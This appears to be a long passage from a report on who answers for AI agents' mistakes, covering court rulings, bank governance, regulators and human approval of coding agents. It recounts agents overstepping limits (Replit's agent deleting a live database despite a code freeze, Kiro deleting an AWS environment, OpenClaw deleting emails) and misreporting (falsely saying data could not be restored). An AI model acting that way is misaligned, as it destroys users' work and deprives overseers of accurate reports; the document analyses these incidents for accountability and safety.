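Two German courts have since ruled similarly. Two weeks after the Moffatt decision, the regional court in Kiel ruled on a business-information site that used software to gather official notices about companies automatically. The software had attached another firm's notice to the claimant, so visitors read that the claimant faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to run the software and publish the results. In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement.

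OpenAI won a comparable case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, soon established that the story was wrong, and published nothing. The court found that no reasonable reader in that position would have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had not shown negligence.

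OpenAI won largely because ChatGPT's output had misled nobody, and its defence did not depend on treating ChatGPT as a separate party. Moffatt, by contrast, had relied on Air Canada's chatbot and lost money as a result. Warnings can therefore protect a company, but they suit some uses better than others. An airline that told customers not to trust its help service about its own fares would have little reason to offer the service.

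All these disputes concern text that a system wrote. An agent that cancels a booking or pays the wrong person may lead to other claims, and separate law covers whether a supplier shares the loss and whether an agent can commit a company to a deal. But none of these courts let a company avoid responsibility by arguing that its software had acted by itself.

### Who decides what in a private bank

Neither Moffatt nor Rivers had to identify the person at Air Canada who should have noticed the contradiction, but the airline would need to know who it was if it wanted to prevent a repeat.

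Bank of Singapore has tried to settle part of the matter in advance. The private bank, a subsidiary of Singapore's OCBC, has to establish how its clients became wealthy so that it does not help anyone launder money. For each client, a relationship manager and the compliance team set out the findings in a source-of-wealth memo. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, AI agents now read the client's tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, and draft the memo using the bank's guidelines and benchmarks.

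Each of the bank's agents has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or drafting or checking text, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. No agent may decide whether to take on a client, grant credit or accept a risk. People review the work at critical points, including after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and designated reviewers must validate and approve the result.

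These agents can do little direct harm compared with an agent that can move money. The worst they can produce is a bad memo, which becomes dangerous when a person accepts it. Much of the safety therefore depends on the reviewer, who also takes on considerable personal risk. In July 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, imposed penalties totalling S$27.45 million on nine financial institutions after a large money-laundering case. Their failings included poor checks on where clients' wealth had come from. MAS also took action against 18 individuals, including senior managers and relationship managers. Bank of Singapore was not one of the nine, and the failings dated from before banks gave this work to agents. Still, anyone who approves a source-of-wealth memo in Singapore knows that MAS may later ask about it.

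The bank's account identifies the reviewers but not who answers for the agents' design or for the decision to use them. PwC Singapore, part of the professional services network, describes the division of duties more fully for an application that drafts research and analysis for internal reports. A user chooses the sections, and three agents, working mostly in sequence, find the information and write a first draft from templates that PwC maintains. The duties below are PwC's, but the failures are invented examples of what each role might have to answer for.

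| Role | Duty at PwC Singapore | A failure it might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case owner | Confirm that the use is appropriate and meets a business need; make sure human oversight is in place | Staff rely on drafts for client advice, which nobody approved |
| Technology risk team | Help assess security, compliance and other risks; advise on controls | The team overlooks that an agent can read confidential files |
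| Builders (the firm's "AI Factory") | Choose the model, write the prompts, set up tools and safeguards, manage updates | A new model version starts leaving out sources |
| Reviewers (users and subject specialists) | Check accuracy, completeness and method before anyone relies on the text | A figure in the report contradicts the source beside it |

This division makes the people who can test model updates responsible for them. If PwC had left updates to its users, an auditor might have had to work out alone why a tool that was reliable last month no longer was. PwC also holds the owner accountable for ensuring that oversight exists, so the owner remains responsible after appointing a reviewer.

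It is less clear who answers for the result when the risk team advises a control and the owner declines it. Presumably the owner does, but only if somebody wrote the advice down. Another weakness is that the reviewer sees every draft, so the builders and the risk team can always say that the reviewer should have caught a defect, whatever caused it.

IMDA's general scheme extends further up the organisation, to board members and executives, who set the goals for agents, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Cybersecurity staff set baseline protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the rules and report faults. Like the bank's account, PwC's description comes from the company itself and includes no case of a reviewer rejecting a draft or an owner withdrawing an agent.

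### What financial supervisors expect

Banks have less freedom than most companies to decide who answers for their agents, because supervisors set expectations about accountability. The most recent come from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear lines of accountability.

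*Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology rules, confirms that the guidelines cover AI agents. The expectations on oversight and risk-management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on AI life-cycle controls and staff capability take effect a year later. Institutions that buy their agents are still covered, because they also answer for AI that third parties develop or operate in the services they deliver, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

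Breaking an MAS guideline is not in itself an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when assessing the firm's risk. The guidelines are general, and MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance firms need on agents.

Some of that detail may come from a white paper that MAS published with banks and technology firms in July. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before it happens, to keep it within a set mandate and risk limits. The framework is meant for agents that act too fast for people to supervise. It also changes who answers for a mistake, because if software approves a payment that falls below a limit, the person to question is whoever set the limit. These checkpoints suit payments better than source-of-wealth memos, because a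 simple limit can't be used to distinguish a plausible family fortune from an invented one.

Under the United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in the post. The regime applies to business activities whatever tools the bank uses, so it covers an agent's work without mentioning agents. UK regulators considered a separate senior role for AI and decided not to create one, which leaves some doubt about how much a manager has to understand about AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to clarify this by the end of the year.

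US supervisors have taken the opposite approach to scope. Since 2011, banks had followed guidance on model risk, which is the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. It centred on "effective challenge", meaning that informed people outside the team that built a model should examine it critically and be able to get it changed. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced that guidance and excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version because, they said, the technology was still changing quickly. The agents that now write American banks' memos therefore fall outside the model risk guidance, though the banks remain subject to general rules on sound risk management.

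The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, has called for tighter controls on agentic AI, warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (The Business Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). Ravi Menon, who used to head MAS, has asked why a bank would give an agent looser limits than it gives an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, 2026). His comparison is a good guide to what an agent should be permitted to do, but it is less useful for deciding who should be accountable. Nobody can penalise an agent, so someone else has to bear the consequences of its mistakes, and it isn't obvious that anyone deserves to.

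### Whether anyone deserves the blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. On Matthias's account, a person is responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. The engineer who designs a lift meets this condition because the lift follows rules the engineer laid down. A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and that a society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm they do.

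The bank's agents match this description only in part. A language model has normally finished its training before the bank uses it, so it does not change its rules from one client to the next. But nobody specified those rules the way the engineer did for the lift. Matthias's premise therefore holds for particular errors, because no one at the bank can predict which dividend an agent will misread.

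I think the argument asks for too much foresight, one might say; many forms of responsibility do not need it.

A bank can know that some of its agents' memos will be wrong even if it cannot predict which ones. It can run the agents on old client files, count the errors, and decide whether its reviewers are likely to catch them. It chose the model, the documents and the instructions, and it could have left the drafting to people. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), similarly argued against Matthias that whether anyone answers for an autonomous machine depends on the arrangements people make around it, and that a responsibility gap would be the result of their choices. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took much the same approach. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, without asking whether it could have predicted the chatbot's reply.

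This answers Matthias well for the organisation, but less well for the people in it. At the bank, a committee approved the project, a technical team picked the model and a manager set the targets, and each may have acted sensibly on what they knew. Individuals can be blamed only for their own faults, so sometimes nobody will be to blame. The law can still make a company compensate the client or customer without finding an individual at fault.

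In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish the lack of anyone to blame from other problems, including people's failure to see that preventing harm is their job. A division of duties like PwC's can do a lot to prevent that failure, because the builders then know before anything goes wrong that they are responsible for catching a bad model update.

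### The reviewer who signs the memo

An organisation that has not settled these duties may blame the person closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because they usually relied on automation. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' mistakes.

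The bank's reviewer is in a better position than those pilots. Nobody has to approve a memo within minutes, and the reviewer can ask the client for another document. Whether it would be fair to blame the reviewer still depends on how much time, knowledge and power they have.

Bank of Singapore said in 2025 that its tool had cut the time needed to write a memo from ten days to an hour. The faster drafting is harmless if the bank leaves reviewers enough time to check the memos. If a client's file has 200 pages and a careful reader needs two minutes per page, checking a memo against the whole file takes almost seven hours. A reviewer who had to approve six memos in an eight-hour day would have 80 minutes for each, enough to read 40 pages, or a fifth of the file. The bank has not published its reviewers' workload, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have enough time.

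The bank's reviewers start with an advantage in knowledge. Relationship managers have met the client, and compliance officers know how launderers disguise money, so they can judge whether a client's story makes sense. They are less able to notice what a memo leaves out. If an agent reports three dividends correctly but skips a loan agreement showing that the client borrowed the money that funded them, the memo will still read well. Links from each figure to its source page would help a reviewer find wrong figures, but they wouldn't reveal the missing loan. Experience helps reviewers notice such omissions, but it may fade, because staff who have only corrected an agent's drafts never learn to work through a file themselves. IMDA calls this a loss of tradecraft. Even simple checks sometimes fail. The sums in Moffatt involved only about a dozen figures, and two errors still reached the published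 decision.

No memo goes through without the reviewer's approval, but a refusal may delay a client who would bring in millions. A relationship manager whose bonus depends on new money therefore has a reason not to refuse. A compliance officer with separate pay and a separate boss is better placed to say no. Neither reviewer can change the model, the prompts or the daily target. Under the old American guidance on models, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, and a reviewer may be competent but have little incentive or influence.

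Blaming an individual is sometimes entirely fair. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a solicitor who had filed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The client had researched them with the help of AI, and the solicitor had not checked them. Checking a citation takes a few minutes, any solicitor knows how to do it, and nothing obliged this one to file without doing so. The court referred the solicitor to the professional regulator. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, so it did not treat the matter as only one person's carelessness.

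By the same standard, a bank reviewer should answer for a false figure that the page beside it plainly contradicts. If the agents misread the same kind of tax form in 50 memos, the builders should answer, because they can see the pattern and correct it. If reviewers have 80 minutes for a seven-hour job, the fault lies with whoever set the target, or with the use-case owner who knew about it and did not change it.

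These judgements need evidence that a bank has to collect before anything goes wrong: how long each review took, what the reviewer could see, and whether anyone had complained about the workload. The bank also needs to reassess the arrangement whenever the agents' work changes. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a letter to the editor, urges banks to check whether the points at which an agent must turn to a person still match the risks as it takes on new tasks. Bank of Singapore's agents only draft for now. If the bank later let them request documents from clients or close routine files, a reviewer who sees only the finished memo would be answering for steps they had not seen.

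## Replit and Amazon: coding agents that damaged live systems

At Bank of Singapore, a person reads every memo before the bank relies on it. Coding agents often work with less supervision because much of their value lies in running commands. Some of those commands immediately change systems that customers are using. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and changed the product. Five months later, according to press reports, Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to delete the environment in which one of the company's cloud services ran. Amazon changed its procedures but insisted that the cause was "user error, not AI error".

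### A live database at SaaStr

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for people starting software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days on Replit building an app around a database of business contacts. He was vibe coding, which means describing what the software should do and having an AI system write it. Replit advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding and promoted its tools to people who could not program, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

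Lemkin had ordered a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing for the time being. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". But the agent could still write to the database. SaaStr explained afterwards that Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, so an agent allowed to experiment on test data could also change real records. When some of its queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

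The freeze was only an instruction in the prompt, and Replit offered no way to enforce it in software. On 20 July Lemkin tried again to stop all changes, but the agent made another within seconds. Either separate databases or a freeze that removed the agent's write permission would have prevented the loss.

When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and destroyed months of work. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, and other reporters quoted this confession at length, but it is poor evidence of what went wrong. A language model's account of its own motives is just more generated text, in this case a reply to an accusing question, and the agent was wrong about the months of work, since Lemkin had been building the app for only days. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never posted the exact prompts or the full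 sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell whether something else in the conversation triggered the deletion. It also doubted that such a new project counted as a production system, meaning one that real users depend on.

Accounts also differ over what Lemkin had warned the agent not to do. SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change code during the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin mentioning the eleven warnings in a video about other faults, including 4,000 people the agent had invented. The agent disregarded written orders in both versions, but only SaaStr links those orders to the freeze.

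The agent then made matters worse by replying that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and by 19 July it had worked. Nolan credits Lemkin with recovering the data manually, while *Fast Company*, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both accounts may describe the same event, since Lemkin would have used a feature that Replit supplied. Replit's introductory documentation already described the feature and stated that it covered database changes. Lemkin told Nolan that the right response next time would be to challenge a claim that data can't be restored. That is sensible, but people who can't program may rely on the agent for what they know about the platform, which leaves them little to check its answers against.

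Replit accepted responsibility quickly. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and, NDTV reported, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days Replit began to separate test databases from live ones. It also gave the agent access to its documentation, improved the restore function and started work on a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. SaaStr asked only "Our fault?" about its own part in the loss, and added that it had never imagined the test and live databases were one.

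According to Replit's *Production Databases*, the agent can no longer modify a live database directly. It can still affect one indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the test database carry over when the user publishes the app. If the agent removes the column of phone numbers from the test database and the user publishes without noticing, the live phone numbers are deleted too. Replit lets users preview such changes and restore a live database to an earlier moment. The final check is therefore left to the user, who may not know enough about databases to recognise a harmful change.

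### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, and its Cost Explorer feature shows them what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer went down for 13 hours in one region after engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026). The newspaper's four sources said the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment, roughly the servers and settings on which the feature ran.

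Nobody has published the instruction that Kiro received. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper only that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same access. A second person would normally have had to approve such changes, but the engineers did not need that approval.

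Amazon replied on 20 February with a public correction. It blamed the interruption on a misconfigured role, meaning a set of access rights that was too broad, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon said that the event had affected one service in one of 39 regions, that no customer had enquired about it, and that the company had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

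The two accounts overlap more than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests. In both, an engineer had too much access and Cost Explorer was interrupted. Amazon "neither confirmed nor denied" that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon's correction does not include the length of the interruption.

The Financial Times and Amazon disagree more directly about a second incident. The newspaper reported that another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. In its correction, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So there seems to have been a second event, but they still disagree about which part of the company it affected and how much AI contributed to it.

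Neither account explains what happened just before the deletion. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. If that setting was on, the engineer presumably approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding what it would do. If someone had turned it off, the agent went ahead without a human check. Amazon's explanation about permissions fits both possibilities. In either case, a second reviewer might have caught the mistake, and a role without permission to delete a live environment would have prevented the deletion.

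### An inbox with one person in charge

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory. Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to a real one. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The real inbox was much larger. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent's working memory filled up, and when the software compressed the earlier conversation to make room, it dropped the instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting emails. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer hosting it to shut down its processes.

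Goldman (2026) reported that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". The agent was supposed to make suggestions, which required only permission to read, but it also had permission to delete. Yue had chosen the permissions, written the instruction and supervised the work alone. In a company, an administrator might have refused permission to delete, or a colleague might have asked how to stop the agent remotely. The weeks of successful testing also gave Yue false confidence, because the test inbox was too small to trigger the fault.

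### How much each of them controlled

| Decision | Replit's agent at SaaStr | Kiro at Amazon | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the agent | Replit, using Anthropic's models | Amazon | An open-source project |
| Who gave it access to live data | Replit, by default, once SaaStr had put real records in the app | Amazon | Yue |
| Who could have blocked the deletion in software | Replit | Amazon | Yue, by granting only permission to read |
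| Who took the blame in public | Replit's chief executive | Amazon, which blamed a user's access rights | Yue |

Amazon had about as much control as any deployer can have. It built Kiro, assigned the engineers' roles, wrote the approval rules and operated the service that failed. It also had a suitable safeguard, since a second person normally approved such changes, but this did not work because the engineers could proceed without that approval. Control over an agent only allows a deployer to set limits, and Amazon had not set them here.

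SaaStr had far less control. It could not split the database or enforce a freeze, because Replit had designed the platform without either feature. A large company might have negotiated them in its contract, but Lemkin was on a plan that cost $25 a month plus usage, and he accepted the defaults. SaaStr did control whether to put real records in the app and whether to keep a copy elsewhere. The *Replit* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists Replit as both developer and deployer. This reflects how much Replit had decided, but leaves out SaaStr's decision to trust a new tool with real data.

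### Testing the claim of user error

The core of Amazon's argument is sound. An agent can do only what its permissions allow, and a person sets those permissions. If a role allows its holder to delete a live environment, the access system will accept the deletion whether it comes from an agent, a faulty script or an engineer who has typed the wrong name. By narrowing the role, the company can block all three without waiting for a better model or finding out why the agent deleted the environment. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

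The comparison with other tools is weak. A script deletes an environment only if someone has written the deletion into it, whereas Kiro, according to the Financial Times, was supposed to fix a problem and chose to do so by deleting the environment. The misconfigured role explains why nothing stopped the deletion, but not why the agent attempted it.

A role can also be safe for a person and unsafe for an agent. Engineers often have permission to do far more than they ever will, for example because they might need it in an emergency. Employers tolerate this because they can rely on an engineer's training and fear of causing an outage. An agent with the same role gets all of that access, but the employer doesn't have the same assurance about how the agent will use it. Treating an agent as an extension of its operator would therefore have been a mistake even if every engineer's role had been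 set correctly by the standards for people.

A person with Kiro's permissions might also have deleted the environment in December. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a normal way to clear a fault when nothing depends on it, and a tired engineer can mistake a live system for a test one. A company could test this by setting the same simulated fault for a group of engineers and for repeated runs of the agent, with equal access, and counting how many of each delete something that others rely on. Until someone publishes such results, Amazon's claim that the AI's involvement was a coincidence and the claim that no human would have deleted the environment both remain unproven.

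Permissions don't help when an agent's mistake reaches the system through a person. This happened in Amazon's retail business in March 2026, when its shopping site suffered four serious incidents in one week, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. In a second public correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, and added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

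Giving the tool a narrower role would not have prevented that incident, because the engineer made the change with proper authority. Amazon could have removed the old page or marked it as out of date, as Cyber Sierra did with the documents behind its questionnaires, and the engineer could have checked the advice. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. The engineer made an error, but that does not seem to be a reason to discount the tool's error.

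The word "user" could also mean the engineer who ran Kiro, whoever set up the role, or Amazon as a whole. All of these are within Amazon, so the phrase does not relieve the company of responsibility for the outage. It does protect the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon sells to other firms. If Kiro deleted a customer's environment under an equally permissive role, the same phrase would place the fault with the customer.

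A dispute of that kind followed in April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds to a coding agent and blamed his suppliers, including the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus. Many readers blamed Crane instead, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Replit could likewise have blamed Lemkin, who had ignored the documentation and kept real data in an experimental app. That defence would have been weak, because Replit had sold the product to people with no coding skills and had designed the shared database itself.

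Who has to act depends on the explanation. If the access was wrong, the staff who administer permissions have to give agents their own narrower roles and make a second approval impossible to skip. If the agent chose badly, its builder and the model's supplier have to make it check what depends on a system before deleting anything and report truthfully what it has done. Replit did some of both when it separated the databases and gave its agent the documentation.

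Managers have work to do as well, because somebody decided to use agents on live systems. Amazon had set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely, according to the Financial Times. There is no evidence that this target led to the December outage, but a company that presses its staff to use agents should expect some to skip checks. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from the finding. Compulsory peer review is a reasonable response, but reviewers tire of approving requests, so it does not justify leaving permissions broad.

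"User error" is therefore a fair description of the fault that Amazon could fix fastest, but it does not justify adding "not AI error", because an outage can have two causes. A company that recognises only one of them will have no reason to fix the other.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

These incidents became public almost by accident. Lemkin was already posting about his project every day, and Yue and Crane described their losses on social media. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon wrote an internal report on the December outage but never released it. The story came out because employees spoke to a newspaper. A company that loses a database for an afternoon and restores it from a backup has little reason to tell anyone, particularly if it sells agents. The known cases therefore over-represent people with large followings and companies that reporters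 watch closely.

Even a company's own records may undercount incidents involving AI. The briefing note for Amazon's retail meeting in March at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026), someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintains that AI tools played a part in only one incident, so the deletion may have been a correction. Either way, someone searching for AI failures will not find an incident filed under "access control".

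Public databases depend largely on press reports and inherit their mistakes. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes at least two AWS outages to unauthorised changes by Kiro. The Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed the changes in December and that the earlier outage involved a different tool. Accounts of Yue's case also differ. TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted and Goldman reports that an entire inbox was, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an agent that "tried" to delete emails. A researcher grading incidents by severity would get a different answer from each account.

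The databases also lack much of what a deployer would want to know. Press reports seldom give the exact instruction, the model version or the full list of permissions, and all three are incomplete or missing for Kiro. Near misses hardly appear. If an access system had rejected Kiro's deletion, there would have been no outage for the press to report, even though the rejection would have been the best evidence that the control worked.

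Most importantly, nobody outside these companies knows how many tasks agents complete without trouble. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, but even a neutral count would not give a failure rate without the total number of tasks. If the 188 cases came from a million tasks, about one task in 5,300 went wrong. If they came from a billion, it was about one in 5.3 million. Unreported cases would make both rates higher by an unknown amount. The count shows little more than that such damage has happened repeatedly.

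For the same reason, outsiders cannot check Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. Amazon could check it by comparing, say, 10,000 changes that agents made to live systems with 10,000 that engineers made, looking at how many needed an emergency reversal and how much damage they did. It would have to match the changes by difficulty, since engineers may give agents the easier ones. A more basic obstacle, according to Reid and colleagues, is that researchers often have no agreed way to characterise the failures of single agents, let alone measure how often they occur. A deployer can still keep its own count of failures if it decides beforehand what to record and includes the deletions that its access system refused.

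## Tencent's coding agent: human approval of an agent's actions

Amazon responded to the Kiro outage by making a second person approve access to production systems. Many coding agents also request approval from the developer using them, and do so much more often. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, sells one such agent, CodeBuddy, which its own engineers also use. CodeBuddy can plan, write, test and release software, and by default it pauses for approval before almost any action that changes a file or runs a command. The developer can therefore refuse nearly any harmful action, but whether they do depends on how many requests they get and how well they can judge them.

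### What CodeBuddy asks before it acts

Tencent's *Identity and Access Management*, part of the product's documentation, and the company's case study for IMDA give these defaults:

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Reading files in the project | No approval needed |
| Editing files | Approval needed; it can cover the rest of the session |
| Running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) | Approval needed; it can be permanent for that command in that project |
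| Fetching something from the web | Approval needed |
| Using an external tool | Depends on the user's rules; the user must also confirm trust in a newly connected tool server |

Approval for shell commands lasts longer than approval for edits, even though shell commands can do more damage. The reason seems to be that approval for a shell command is meant to cover only that command, while approval to edit covers files in general. But according to Tencent's *Permission Rules*, choosing "don't ask again" stores a prefix of the command, so later commands that begin the same way may also run without a new approval.

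Tencent gives the example of a developer who has permanently allowed a command that downloads documentation. If the agent later adds a second command to it that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the developer for approval again. It splits the combined command into its parts and applies an "allow" rule only if the rule covers every part.

Tencent's *Security* says that any suspicious command needs manual approval, even one the user has already allowed. *Permission Rules* describes a weaker safeguard, in which permissions from the developer's own settings take effect before the safety check and can bypass it. If so, a developer who has allowed every command of the version-control program Git has also allowed the one that overwrites a team's shared history. A deployer would have to test the agent to find out which account is right.

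Each project can change the defaults through a settings file stored with its code. Tencent suggests looser settings for an internal documentation site or a prototype without live credentials, and stricter ones for a project that can reach secrets, sensitive data or production systems. Developers can loosen the rules further on their own machines, up to a mode that skips almost all approval prompts. Their personal settings generally override the organisation's, but a "deny" rule takes precedence wherever it appears, so an organisation should write any limit it wants to enforce as a deny rule. Even then, a rule against editing a folder doesn't stop a Python script from writing to it, so Tencent recommends a sandbox to prevent this.

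### How review wears out

Reid and colleagues warn that scrutiny weakens in several ways when agents work faster than people can check them. Reviewers can develop automation bias, where they trust a system's output, stop forming their own view and miss its errors. They can also develop decision fatigue over many similar requests, until they approve them by reflex. Their skills can fade too, as might happen to bank staff who only correct an agent's drafts. The company may not notice these problems, because approvals still arrive on time.

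Evidence on loss of skill is still limited. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Balepur and colleagues, who found that students using coding agents initially completed more of their tasks but understood the code less well.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides more evidence about tedious and unclear approval requests. It analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. The reports only cover cases where files were damaged, so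 they don't show how often review prevents damage.

CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language to make its approval requests clearer. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Tencent's sample explanation describes a database backup as "a read-only operation". The command doesn't change the database, but it writes a full copy of the data to another folder, which matters if the data includes customers' details. The explanation also appears to come from the agent that proposes the command, so if the agent misunderstands the command, the explanation will probably be wrong too.

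### What reviewers catch in experiments

Anthropic, the American company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, has tested how people respond to approval prompts. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused.

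Anthropic also tried the same commands on auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The model blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 commands that the model allowed, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943, hardly more than the model alone.

Anthropic benefits commercially when people let its agent run for longer. The testers were not working on their own code, and someone whose own database is at risk may read requests more carefully. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. That looks like fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking through them fastest from the start.

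People did much better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged every action, another left the judging to a model, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

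The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Settings like CodeBuddy's could fail in the same way if users keep "ask" as the rule and then approve whatever comes up.

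Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action stopped about 60 per cent of the overreach, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. Yan's participants judged only 18 requests, described in everyday terms, and more than a third were overreach, so they had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to a developer's normal work.

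### What developers do at work

Tencent's case study does not report how often its engineers refuse a request, but Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code. Users approve 97 per cent of individual permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read plans. Approving a plan takes one decision about the whole task, which the user presumably already has in mind. Individual requests interrupt the work, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

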